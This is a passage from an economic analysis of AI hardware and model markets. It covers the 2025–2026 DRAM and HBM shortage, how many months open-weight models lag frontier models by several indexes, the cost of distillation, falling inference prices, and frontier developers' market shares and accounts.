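times what it was. Moving a fifth of the wafers at a ratio of three removes 20% of the ordinary memory and adds HBM equal to only 6.7% of the old total. The world ends up with 13% fewer bits, before any new factories open.

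The research firm TrendForce tracks the prices that large buyers and memory makers agree on each quarter. The table shows its figures for ordinary DRAM, except in the second and third quarters of 2026, when the figures cover DRAM contracts in general. They come from IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, a Chinese news report.

| Quarter | Price change on the previous quarter | Earlier forecasts for that quarter |
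|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45 to 50% | +8 to 13%, then +18 to 23% |
| Q1 2026 | +90 to 95% (February forecast) | +55 to 60% |
| Q2 2026 | about +80% | |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% | |
| Q4 2026 | +10 to 15% (forecast) | |

If the February forecast was right, contract prices rose about sevenfold in a year. The last column shows how wrong memory price forecasts can be, which matters for anyone writing an indicator about memory. TrendForce follows this market full time, and its first forecast for the end of 2025 was still too low by a factor of about four.

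Counterpoint puts the rise in DRAM revenue at 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce's figures, reported in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, show a similar rise of 365%, with quarterly revenue growing from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion. Average revenue per bit rose less than headline contract prices, partly because long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of all purchases.

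HBM caused only part of the shortage. Evertiq reports that cloud companies also ordered large amounts of ordinary server memory as running AI models became a bigger part of their business. PC makers therefore compete with data centres both for the wafers that could become HBM and for the DDR5 itself.

### When AI crowds out other chips

Other chip buyers benefit from AI if it gets them more for their money, but at present they are paying more for less because AI is crowding them out. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. TrendForce warns in its fourth-quarter outlook, reported in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*, that PC memory supply may shrink in 2027 as factories turn to server products. PC brands are fitting smaller solid-state drives to save money. Memory makers are giving up GDDR6, the older graphics memory, and AI chips now lead demand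 for its successor, GDDR7. As a result, gamers, whose purchases funded the chip that made modern AI possible, have to outbid AI companies for the memory on their graphics cards.

Other producers have filled a little of the gap. The Taiwanese company Nanya, which makes older types of memory, had revenue of almost $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly seven times as much as a year earlier. That was only about 2% of the market.

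This damage to PC buyers occurs because memory makers can shift capacity from ordinary memory to HBM, so it isn't evidence that AI hardware is hard to repurpose. If the two came from completely separate factories, the move to HBM would not have hurt PC buyers. The same flexibility would protect memory makers if AI demand collapsed, since they could go back to making memory for phones and PCs, though at much lower prices.

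A small test in the other direction has shown that memory capacity can be repurposed, but not quickly or completely. In October 2025, TrendForce expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3e from early 2026 and thought makers might move capacity back to DDR5. By September 2026, makers had raised the share of smaller server modules to suit their customers, but component shortages, limited packaging and testing capacity, and inflexible production lines still kept supply from matching orders.

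The evidence is thinner for logic chips. Deloitte expects that few factories would sit idle if AI demand fell, because AI chips are a tiny part of output, though it makes an exception for companies that specialise in certain kinds of packaging and memory. It puts AI chips at 0.2% of all chips sold, but its own counts (under 20 million out of roughly a trillion) give about 0.002%. Neither figure is a good measure of capacity, since one large accelerator uses as much silicon as many simple chips. AI chips' share of wafers, broken down by process generation, would be a much better measure.

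### Whether specialised production keeps up with demand

Another of Muireall's indicators is that production of specialised hardware is "always scaling to meet demand" (+1A). The reasoning is probably that AI companies then depend on new specialised output because they can't draw on a stock of general hardware. The wording is awkward, though, because a shortage, when production fails to meet demand, would also be evidence of this dependence.

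The ratio used earlier to detect spare hardware avoids the problem. For memory, this *supply response* is the percentage change in bits shipped divided by the percentage change in price per bit.

Counterpoint says that DRAM shipments rose by about 4% in the third quarter of 2026, but TechRadar's report of the figure doesn't make clear whether that is over a quarter or a year. If it is over a year, the price per bit rose about 350%, so shipments rose by about 0.01% for each 1% rise in price. If it is over a quarter, TrendForce's figure of a 24.5% rise in revenue implies that the price rose about 20%, so shipments rose by about 0.2% for each 1% rise in price. Supply responded weakly to price in either case. Deloitte cites an estimate by the trade association SEMI that silicon wafer shipments across the wider industry grew by only 5.4% in 2025, when chip revenue was growing by 22%.

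The shortage also affects AI companies. IT之家 reports that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. Each GPU would have a third less memory, but the same number of memory chips would supply 50% more GPUs. Each gigabit would cost 10 to 20% more in 2027, because every stack needs a base chip regardless of its height.

Memory suppliers expect tight supply into 2028 and beyond, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Companies negotiating long contracts have an interest in predicting a long shortage. Memory makers have also been cautious about investment. In an outlook written before most of the price rises, Deloitte projected that DRAM makers' capital spending would grow by 14% in 2026, to $61 billion. The shortage would be a physical bottleneck (2C) only if it lasted because nobody could build factories fast enough, rather than because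 sellers feared the next slump.

A memory shortage alone does little to distinguish the three growth outcomes, because memory has had booms before. Counterpoint puts the peak of the 2018 boom at about $1 per gigabit for server memory. The supply response is more informative, because explosive growth requires much higher output, not just higher prices. A forecaster could ask whether the three large makers' filings will show at least 40% more DRAM bits shipped in 2028 than in 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of this is 0.1 under normal growth, 0.2 under limited transformation and 0.6 under explosive growth. If the filings showed such an increase, a starting forecast of 50%, 35% and 15% for the three outcomes would change to 24%, 33% and 43%. If they didn't, it would change to 57%, 35% and 8%.

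### One platform chip or many specialised chips

Prytkova and Vannuccini ask whether AI will split the chip industry into separate markets or lead to a new general-purpose product. In their model, the value of a chip depends on its efficiency $E$ (speed for a given amount of power) and its flexibility $S$ (the share of all software it can run):

$$V_i = E_i S_i, \qquad S_i = s_i + \rho_i s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of software written for chip $i$, $s_j$ the share written for its rival, and $\rho_i$ the part of the rival's software that chip $i$ can also run.

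Their example compares an ordinary processor with an AI chip. At first, 10% of software suits the AI chip, which can also run 5% of the rest. The ordinary processor can run 30% of the AI software. Flexibility is 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.93 for the processor and 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.145 for the AI chip, so the AI chip has to be 6.4 times as efficient to be worth the same. If the AI chip's percentages double to 20% and 10%, it needs to be only 3.1 times as efficient. A modest increase in the software a chip can run can therefore add as much value as a very large improvement in its hardware.

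When two companies compete on price, chip $i$ wins the following share of buyers, where $d$ is the cost to a buyer of a chip that doesn't suit its work:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{V_i - V_j}{6d}$$

If chip $i$ is ahead in value by 0.3, it takes the whole market when $d$ is 0.1 but only 55% when $d$ is 1. Several kinds of chip therefore stay on the market when buyers have very different needs, and the industry fragments. Buyers with similar mixtures of work tend to settle on one *platform chip* that contains several kinds of processor.

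Prytkova and Vannuccini are partly replying to Thompson and Spanuth, who expected specialised chips to break up general-purpose computing. They object that Thompson and Spanuth treated speed as the only thing buyers want and the processor as the whole product. A general-purpose product could instead be a platform, a chip on which ordinary and AI processors sit side by side. Apple's M1, which combines ordinary, graphics and AI processors, was an early example. The model uses illustrative numbers and has no explicit production costs, so it can't predict which outcome will win. But it suggests that platforms are more likely in phones and laptops, which do many jobs on one device, and that separate chips are more likely in cloud computing, where a company can fill whole buildings with chips for a single job. Google's separate chips for training and inference fit the second pattern.

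Muireall counts continued **fragmentation of the industry** as a sign of limited headroom (+2B), but the reading depends on which part of the industry is measured. Chip design has attracted many companies. Prytkova and Vannuccini count 115 firms with patents on AI-style processor designs in 2014 to 2016, compared with 77 for conventional designs. Manufacturing is much more concentrated. VerWey (2022), in *The Other Artificial Intelligence Hardware Problem*, notes that TSMC made all of the most celebrated AI chips and sees this concentration as a long-term risk to innovation. In DRAM, the top three makers' share of revenue fell from 91.5% to 87.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, too small a drop to count as fragmentation. The indicator should specify one layer, such as the number of companies that design at least 5% of accelerators by revenue.

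**New consortia and chiplet standards** would make it easier for a divided industry to share advances (−1A, −2C). HBM, for example, is an industry standard, so an accelerator designer can buy it from three competing suppliers. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), a public standard since 2022, is meant to do something similar for the links between chiplets. If it succeeds, a maker of car or medical chips could buy a chiplet whose development was already paid for by AI sales and combine it with its own chiplets.

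Founding a consortium proves little, however. The Khronos Group has long maintained OpenCL, an open alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, but Nvidia still has over 90% of data-centre GPU sales. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support 4-bit and 6-bit number formats from the Open Compute Project, an industry body, but also a 4-bit format of Nvidia's own. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared infrastructure and benchmarks that don't depend on one company's hardware. People from Nvidia, Google, AMD and SK hynix helped write it, which shows some interest in cooperation, but the paper doesn't commit their companies to anything. A stricter test is whether at least three products outside AI that join chiplets from different companies, through UCIe or another public standard, are on sale by the end of 2029.

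## Measuring how many training runs open models lag behind

A company can lose money on the models it trains even if its chips keep their value. One of Muireall's indicators is that open-weight models and second-tier competitors lag the best models by about one large training run. Muireall codes this +1C and +1D because rivals that close behind make profits hard to capture and large, uncertain trials unattractive.

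### What a follower saves

Suppose a new training method has a one-in-three chance of working at full scale, and each full-scale trial costs $1 billion. A pioneer would spend an average of $3 billion per success. A rival that waits for the result knows which method works, so it spends at most $1 billion, and perhaps far less if it uses distillation.

The pioneer has to recover its $3 billion mostly before a rival matches its model. If it earns $400 million a month above running costs in that period, it needs 7.5 months to recover the full amount. If a rival catches up after four months, the pioneer is still $1.4 billion short, minus whatever it can earn in competition. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company that expects failed trials (1D) and a short lead (1C) might let someone else go first.

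### Epoch's index and its estimates of the lag

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Few models have taken all the same tests, and a simple average would favour models that took the easy ones. An index can avoid this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, does so with a formula from educational testing. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the probability of success is

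$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The ECI uses a similar idea. Epoch sets its scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May.

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score on that day.
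2. Recalculate the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, to see how much the scores could vary by chance.
3. Find the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. A closed model fails this test if the open model beats it in at least 5% of the recalculations.
4. Count the days since that date, then average over the whole period.

The average lag was four months. The 5% rule counts open models as caught up when they are probably still slightly behind. If an open model had to have the higher score, the average would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on scores alone, but the margin of error on both scores is larger than the difference between them.

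Epoch also measured the gap directly in points and found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier Epoch analysis, estimated the frontier's pace at about 15 points a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap takes 6.4 months to close, which is closer to the six-month figure than to the four-month headline figure.

It is unclear whether the lag has grown. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023, but its detailed estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Four months is well inside that range. The lag also varied a lot within the period. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

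The index also changed between the two estimates. OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the October table, but the two were only 2.7 points apart in the May table. Anyone who tracks the lag over several years should recalculate the old values from the newest edition.

### Government tests and later figures

CAISI's estimate for early 2026 is longer. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about eight months behind the leading US models. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

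The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag only for cyberattack skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models from January to September 2025. The low end of the new range comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, given five attempts at each, matched closed models from four months earlier. The high end comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it can't tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

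Other estimates for cyber skills are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* cites a Lyptus Research study that puts the lag at 5.7 months. A later Epoch analysis by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers the newer GLM-5.3. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, but The Decoder reports that it still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. AISI had warned in July that its range did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps the best closed models made in April.

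The latest general figure, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka measures the lag from the date a closed model first equaled or exceeded the open model's score, so the 93 days should be compared with Epoch's six-month figure rather than its four-month one. The lag may have roughly halved during 2026, but the two figures use different indexes, and Raschka's is for a single day.

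The choice of day matters because the lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. If every new open leader is $L_0$ days behind at release, and a new one arrives every $\tau$ days, the average lag is

$$\bar{L} = L_0 + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

With 64 days at release and a new leader every 90 days, the average would be 109 days.

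A pioneer cares more about how long its own model will stay ahead, and that lead can last much longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind one closed model, but it also outscored Claude Fable 5, which had come out 148 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Another open model may have passed Fable 5 sooner, so Fable 5 led open models on this index for at most 148 days.

Trend lines have been a poor guide to the lag. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't trust the result, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. The doubt was justified, since Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December.

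### Turning months into training runs

Muireall's indicator measures the lag in training runs, which nobody outside the developers can count directly. A rough substitute is the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released them 8.5 months apart, and they score 150.0 and 158.2 on the ECI. The table compares four estimates of the lag with that step and shows how much training compute would grow during each lag if it grew fivefold a year.

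| Lag | Capability gain, in GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 steps | Time, in GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 steps | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Raschka) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 times |
| 4 months (Epoch AI) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| 6 months (Epoch AI, stricter rule) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.2 times |
| 8 months (CAISI) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.9 times |

**By capability**, a four-month lag at 15 points a year equals 5 points, or 0.6 of the 8.2-point step. Epoch's direct estimate of the gap, 8 points, is almost exactly one step. This measure is weak because a gain in points need not come from a new large training run. OpenAI could have gained some of those 8.2 points through better post-training of an existing model. The scores are also uncertain, and the interval for GPT-5 alone runs from 146 to 158.

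**By calendar**, the four-month lag is about half of the 8.5 months. But OpenAI also released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 in between, which divides that period into five upgrades. If each upgrade had needed its own large run, the runs would have been 1.7 months apart on average, and open models would be more than two runs behind. That seems unlikely, because GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Developers rarely disclose which releases started from a new large run, so the time between runs is partly a guess.

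A factor of 1.7 in **training compute** can be converted into a number of training runs only if one knows how much compute grows from one run to the next. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-5 about three times as much as GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.7 is 13% of the first increase and 47% of the second. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and Epoch has no estimate for the leading closed models of 2026.

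A deeper problem with the computing method is that open developers don't repeat the same run. Kimi K2.5 used about a ninth to a twelfth of the computing that Epoch estimates for GPT-5, and less than a third of what GPT-4 used in 2023, yet it scores within 2 points of GPT-5. Measured by computing alone, it would be years behind. The score lag is a better measure for this indicator because customers pay for what a model can do.

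These conversions put open models somewhere between half a training run and one run behind. This roughly matches Muireall's "around one", though the range depends heavily on treating GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 as a single run.

### Benchmarks that flatter open models

Public benchmarks cause the most serious distortion, because developers can train on them or on very similar tasks. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as models only two months older. It lagged by eight months on CAISI's tests, which CAISI chose before seeing the results and some of which are not public.

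| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (moving software between languages, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

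V4 Pro beat the two-month-old Opus 4.6 in mathematics but was far behind it on the last three tests. This may be partly because the first two tests are nearly too easy, which leaves the better models little room to score higher. Models also have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

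Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because old tests can't separate today's models and almost every early model scores near zero on new ones. Even small changes to an index can change the measured gap. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models fell slightly further behind when Artificial Analysis recently added tests to its main index, including one for how often a model makes things up.

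A lag in scores also matters much less if the open model isn't useful yet. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk found that closed models became good enough for practical work in November 2025 and open ones between April and July 2026. That lag of five to eight months may be the most relevant one for a company that sells models, though "good enough" is a judgement.

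### Release dates, secret models and scarce chips

All these lags depend on when companies choose to release their models. Epoch and Raschka both note that closed developers may have better unreleased models, which would make their technical lead longer than the measured one. For this indicator, though, the release date is usually the right one, because customers don't pay for a secret model and rivals can't learn from it that a method works. The exception is when a company uses its secret model to speed up its own research.

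Open developers also wait to publish a model's weights after announcing it. RedMonk finds that this delay has generally grown, and that the reasons for it are now more often commercial than related to safety review. Meta took 96 days to publish the weights of Llama 3.1. If the developer sells access to the model during the delay, the pioneer faces competition from the day of the announcement, so a lag measured to the publication of the weights is too long.

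Some companies have stopped publishing their best models. Meta, for example, moved from the open Llama to the closed Muse Spark. If others did the same, open models would lag further behind even though no developer had become less capable.

Chinese companies make most of the best open models, and US export controls limit their access to chips. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that the US had tightened its rules on data centres that rent out computing capacity, and that Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM, had reportedly delayed its releases. It also reported that Chinese models, then three to six months behind, could fall nine months behind. The nine-month figure is a guess that also assumes closed developers will get better at preventing distillation.

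If the lag did grow for this reason, it would not mean that large runs had become harder to repeat, because a rival with enough chips could still follow quickly. But chips are not the only obstacle. Amazon has far better access to them than Moonshot, yet its Ergo was almost three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Second-tier companies with closed models

Muireall's indicator also covers second-tier competitors, and a pioneer can lose customers to a closed rival as easily as to an open one. Epoch's table from May allows a rough check of three of these competitors.

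Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed two months earlier. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, slightly above o3, which was three months old. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month. Epoch speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took over seven times as much computing as GPT-5, so a second-tier company may be able to take the lead briefly by buying more computing.

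Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 in April 2026, less than the open Kimi K2.6, released the same day. Gemini 3 Pro had passed Qwen's score five months earlier. If Qwen had scored 0.2 points lower, GPT-5 would have been the first model to match it, and the lag would have been more than eight months. The lag for a single model can be very sensitive to noise, which is a good reason to prefer Epoch's averages over many days.

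These three cases suggest that the better-funded closed rivals lag the frontier by less than open models do. The shortest lag of any real competitor matters most for 1C, and in early 2026 it was probably about two months rather than four to eight.

### When the lag would stop fitting

A usable test needs both a lower and an upper limit on the lag. Three months and twelve months seem reasonable, with the lag measured by Epoch's stricter rule and averaged over a year.

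**A lag under three months** would be too short to support 1D. Preparing, training and testing a large model takes at least a few months, so a follower that close must have started before it saw the pioneer's result. It would have taken the same risk as the pioneer, so companies would evidently be willing to bet on unproven methods. Such a short lag would be even worse for profits, so 1C would remain strong.

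A lag of **over twelve months** would weaken 1C, because the pioneer could recover the cost of much larger runs. Twelve months is 1.4 times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so at that pace the pioneer would have had a successor on sale for over three months before anyone matched the original. The limit should apply to second-tier closed companies as well as to open models. Otherwise export controls, or a decision by a few companies to stop publishing weights, could push open models' lag past a year while the pioneer still faced strong competition from closed companies.

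Most of the general estimates for 2026 lie between these limits, and Raschka's 93 days is almost at the lower one. The second-tier closed companies may already be below the lower limit.

Forecasters should record the gap in index points as well as in months, because a constant lag in months can hide a widening gap in capability. If the frontier advances 15 points a year, a four-month lag equals 5 points. If AI began to speed up its own development and the frontier advanced 60 points a year, the same lag would equal 20 points.

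Suppose, for illustration, that a starting forecast gives normal growth 50%, limited transformation 35% and explosive growth 15%. If a lag of over twelve months for both groups has a probability of 0.05 under normal growth, 0.10 under limited transformation and 0.25 under explosive growth, observing that lag would change the forecast to 26%, 36% and 38%. If a lag between three and twelve months has probabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55, observing that instead would change the starting forecast to 54%, 35% and 11%.

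## Checking whether developers keep the profits

The length of a developer's lead matters to driver 1C only because of what the developer earns during it. A two-month lead may be enough for a company with very profitable customers, while an eight-month lead is worth little to a company that loses money on every answer.

### When a training run pays for itself

Suppose a developer spends $C$ on researching and training a model, then sells it for $L$ months at a steady revenue of $R$ a month. For the first $T$ months no rival matches it, and the developer keeps a share $m_1$ of revenue after the cost of running the model. Once rivals catch up, the share falls to $m_2$. The profit is

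$$\Pi = R\,[\,m_1 T + m_2 (L-T)\,] - C$$

Suppose a model costs $2 billion, brings in $500 million of revenue a month for a year, and has a margin of 60% while it leads and 15% after rivals catch up. An eight-month lead gives a profit of $700 million, a four-month lead gives a loss of $200 million, and the developer breaks even with a lead of just under five months. If the margin fell to zero once rivals caught up, the developer would need a lead of 6.7 months to break even.

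If the developer withdraws the model after six months instead of twelve, the loss with a four-month lead grows to $650 million. These numbers are invented, and steady revenue is a poor assumption for companies growing as fast as today's developers, but the formula shows what to look for: margins before and after rivals catch up, how long a model stays on sale, and the cost of research.

### Copying a model by distillation

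One of Muireall's indicators is that small models can be trained cheaply once expensive ones have proved themselves (+1C, +1D). Distillation is the main way to do this. In its original form, a "student" model learns to match the probability $p_T(v)$ that a "teacher" gives to every possible next token $v$, by minimising

$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where $p_S(v)$ is the student's own probability. This teaches the student more than a single correct answer would, because it also learns which wrong answers were nearly right. Outsiders usually see only the text that a closed model writes, so they train the student on that text instead.

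Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025) how little distillation can cost. They collected 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by a Google model, and trained an open 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost $21 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the Alibaba model's score rose from 8 to 17, while the Google model scored 18. Two of the nine extra correct answers came from forcing the Alibaba model to think for longer, which isn't distillation. On graduate-level science questions, it improved from 49% to about 60%, well below the 73% of OpenAI's o1-preview, although it had beaten o1-preview in mathematics.

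The $21 covers only the last step, and leaves out what Alibaba spent on the original model, what Google spent on the teacher model, and what the researchers spent on trials before the successful one. The experiment is from early 2025, and a thousand examples would probably do much less for the long agent tasks that businesses now pay for. The result is good evidence that a reasoning method is cheap to copy once it exists, but only weak evidence that a whole frontier model is cheap to copy.

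A model that is cheap to train also isn't necessarily cheap to run. The student still had 32 billion parameters after distillation, so each token took as much computing as before, and its answers were longer. A distilled model is cheaper to run only if it is smaller than the model it replaces. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that running costs could be a lasting burden, because a developer can't spread them over many customers as it can with training costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last.

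### How fast the price of a capability falls

Estimates of that fall differ enormously, mostly because they follow different things.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The list price of each model for as long as it is on sale | about 7% |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | List prices per token at constant capability | about 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The price of a fixed benchmark score | 80 to 90% |
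| Epoch AI | The cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed level | about 92% |

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, report a fall by a factor of five to ten a year, and Epoch AI reports a factor of 13. Epoch estimated earlier, in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. All of these estimates track the cheapest models on the market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead estimates how price varies with capability across about 500 models, then measures how that relationship changed from January 2025 to July 2026.

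Zhu's 40% is uncertain, since other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores give 29% to 59%. The decline also came in jumps when new models appeared, and it stopped in the first seven months of 2026. Even the price of the cheapest models above a fixed capability fell by only 37 to 57% a year in Zhu's data, so the use of averages isn't the only reason Zhu's estimate differs from the others. Some of the difference may come from the later period.

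The price per token can also fall while the price per completed task rises. If a model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens on a task, the task costs 2 cents. If its successor charges $6 but uses 4,000 tokens, the task costs 2.4 cents. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's figure, so they aren't enough to rule out the 13-fold decline either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Customers can therefore pay much less for last year's capability and still spend more in total.

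These declines don't prove that rivals are competing the profits away, and margins are a better test. Costs have fallen too. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold annual gain to better algorithms alone, and a developer whose costs fall as fast as its prices keeps its margin. Also, many of the price cuts came from OpenAI itself. Zhu attributes 64% of the largest monthly drop, in September 2025, to OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, and almost all of the May 2025 drop to small versions of its GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-R1, from an outside challenger, accounts for about a third of the February 2025 drop. OpenAI may have released its small models because it feared competitors, but prices alone can't establish that.

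### How long a model keeps earning

Muireall counts old models staying in use as a sign against 1C, since a model that earns money for years can repay a large investment. So far, leading models have not stayed in use for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT that October.

A retirement date is a crude measure, though. A developer can remove a model from its chat app while businesses keep paying for it through the programming interface. Early retirement can also be a sign of strong demand, because a developer short of computing power may retire a profitable model when a newer one earns more on the same chips, just as the owner of an old GPU may replace it while it still makes money.

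List prices don't show whether old models keep their customers. Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale hardly moved, which could mean that old models still have loyal customers or that companies don't bother to reprice models few people buy. Usage data would show which explanation is right. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models, publishes each model's share of tokens, so a forecaster could ask whether models more than a year old still handle at least 20% of its traffic at the end of 2028. Old models' share of the whole market is probably higher than their share on OpenRouter, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily.

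### Whether leaders become monopolists

Muireall's monopoly indicator counts against 1B as well as 1C, because a company with no close rivals can wait years for a large project to pay off. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic has 32% of business use of AI models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. The article doesn't name a survey, but its figures match those in a survey published in 2025 by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so they deserve some caution.

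A standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. These three companies alone contribute 32² + 25² + 20² = 2,049, and US antitrust guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But the leader has changed. OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% about two years later. The consumer market is separate and has a different leader. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 finding that use of Claude had risen by over 40% but remained far behind ChatGPT.

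The technical lead has moved even faster. Four developers led Epoch's index within eight months: xAI in July 2025, OpenAI in August, Google in November and Anthropic in February 2026. That turnover is hard to reconcile with monopoly. Globaia, a secondary source, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader in November 2026.

A developer could still gain a monopoly by being the first to have its AI improve its own successors, which might turn a lead of weeks into one that nobody could close. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this is Anthropic's core plan, and that the company warns investors it will lose to rivals if it fails. A fair test of the indicator would be whether one company keeps at least half of business spending on AI models for two years running while its margin after serving costs stays above 60%.

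### What the accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published in October 2026, contains the first detailed public accounts of a company whose main business is frontier models. A US company must file this document before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has not published detailed accounts. Its 2025 figures come from audited accounts leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, who says in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) that the Financial Times verified them. Its 2026 figures come from shareholder documents that The Information reported on.

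| | Revenue | Left after the cost of serving customers | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | 12% | −$2.1 billion |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | $13.07 billion | 43% | −$20.9 billion |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | 39% | −$9.3 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 85% | −$0.7 billion |

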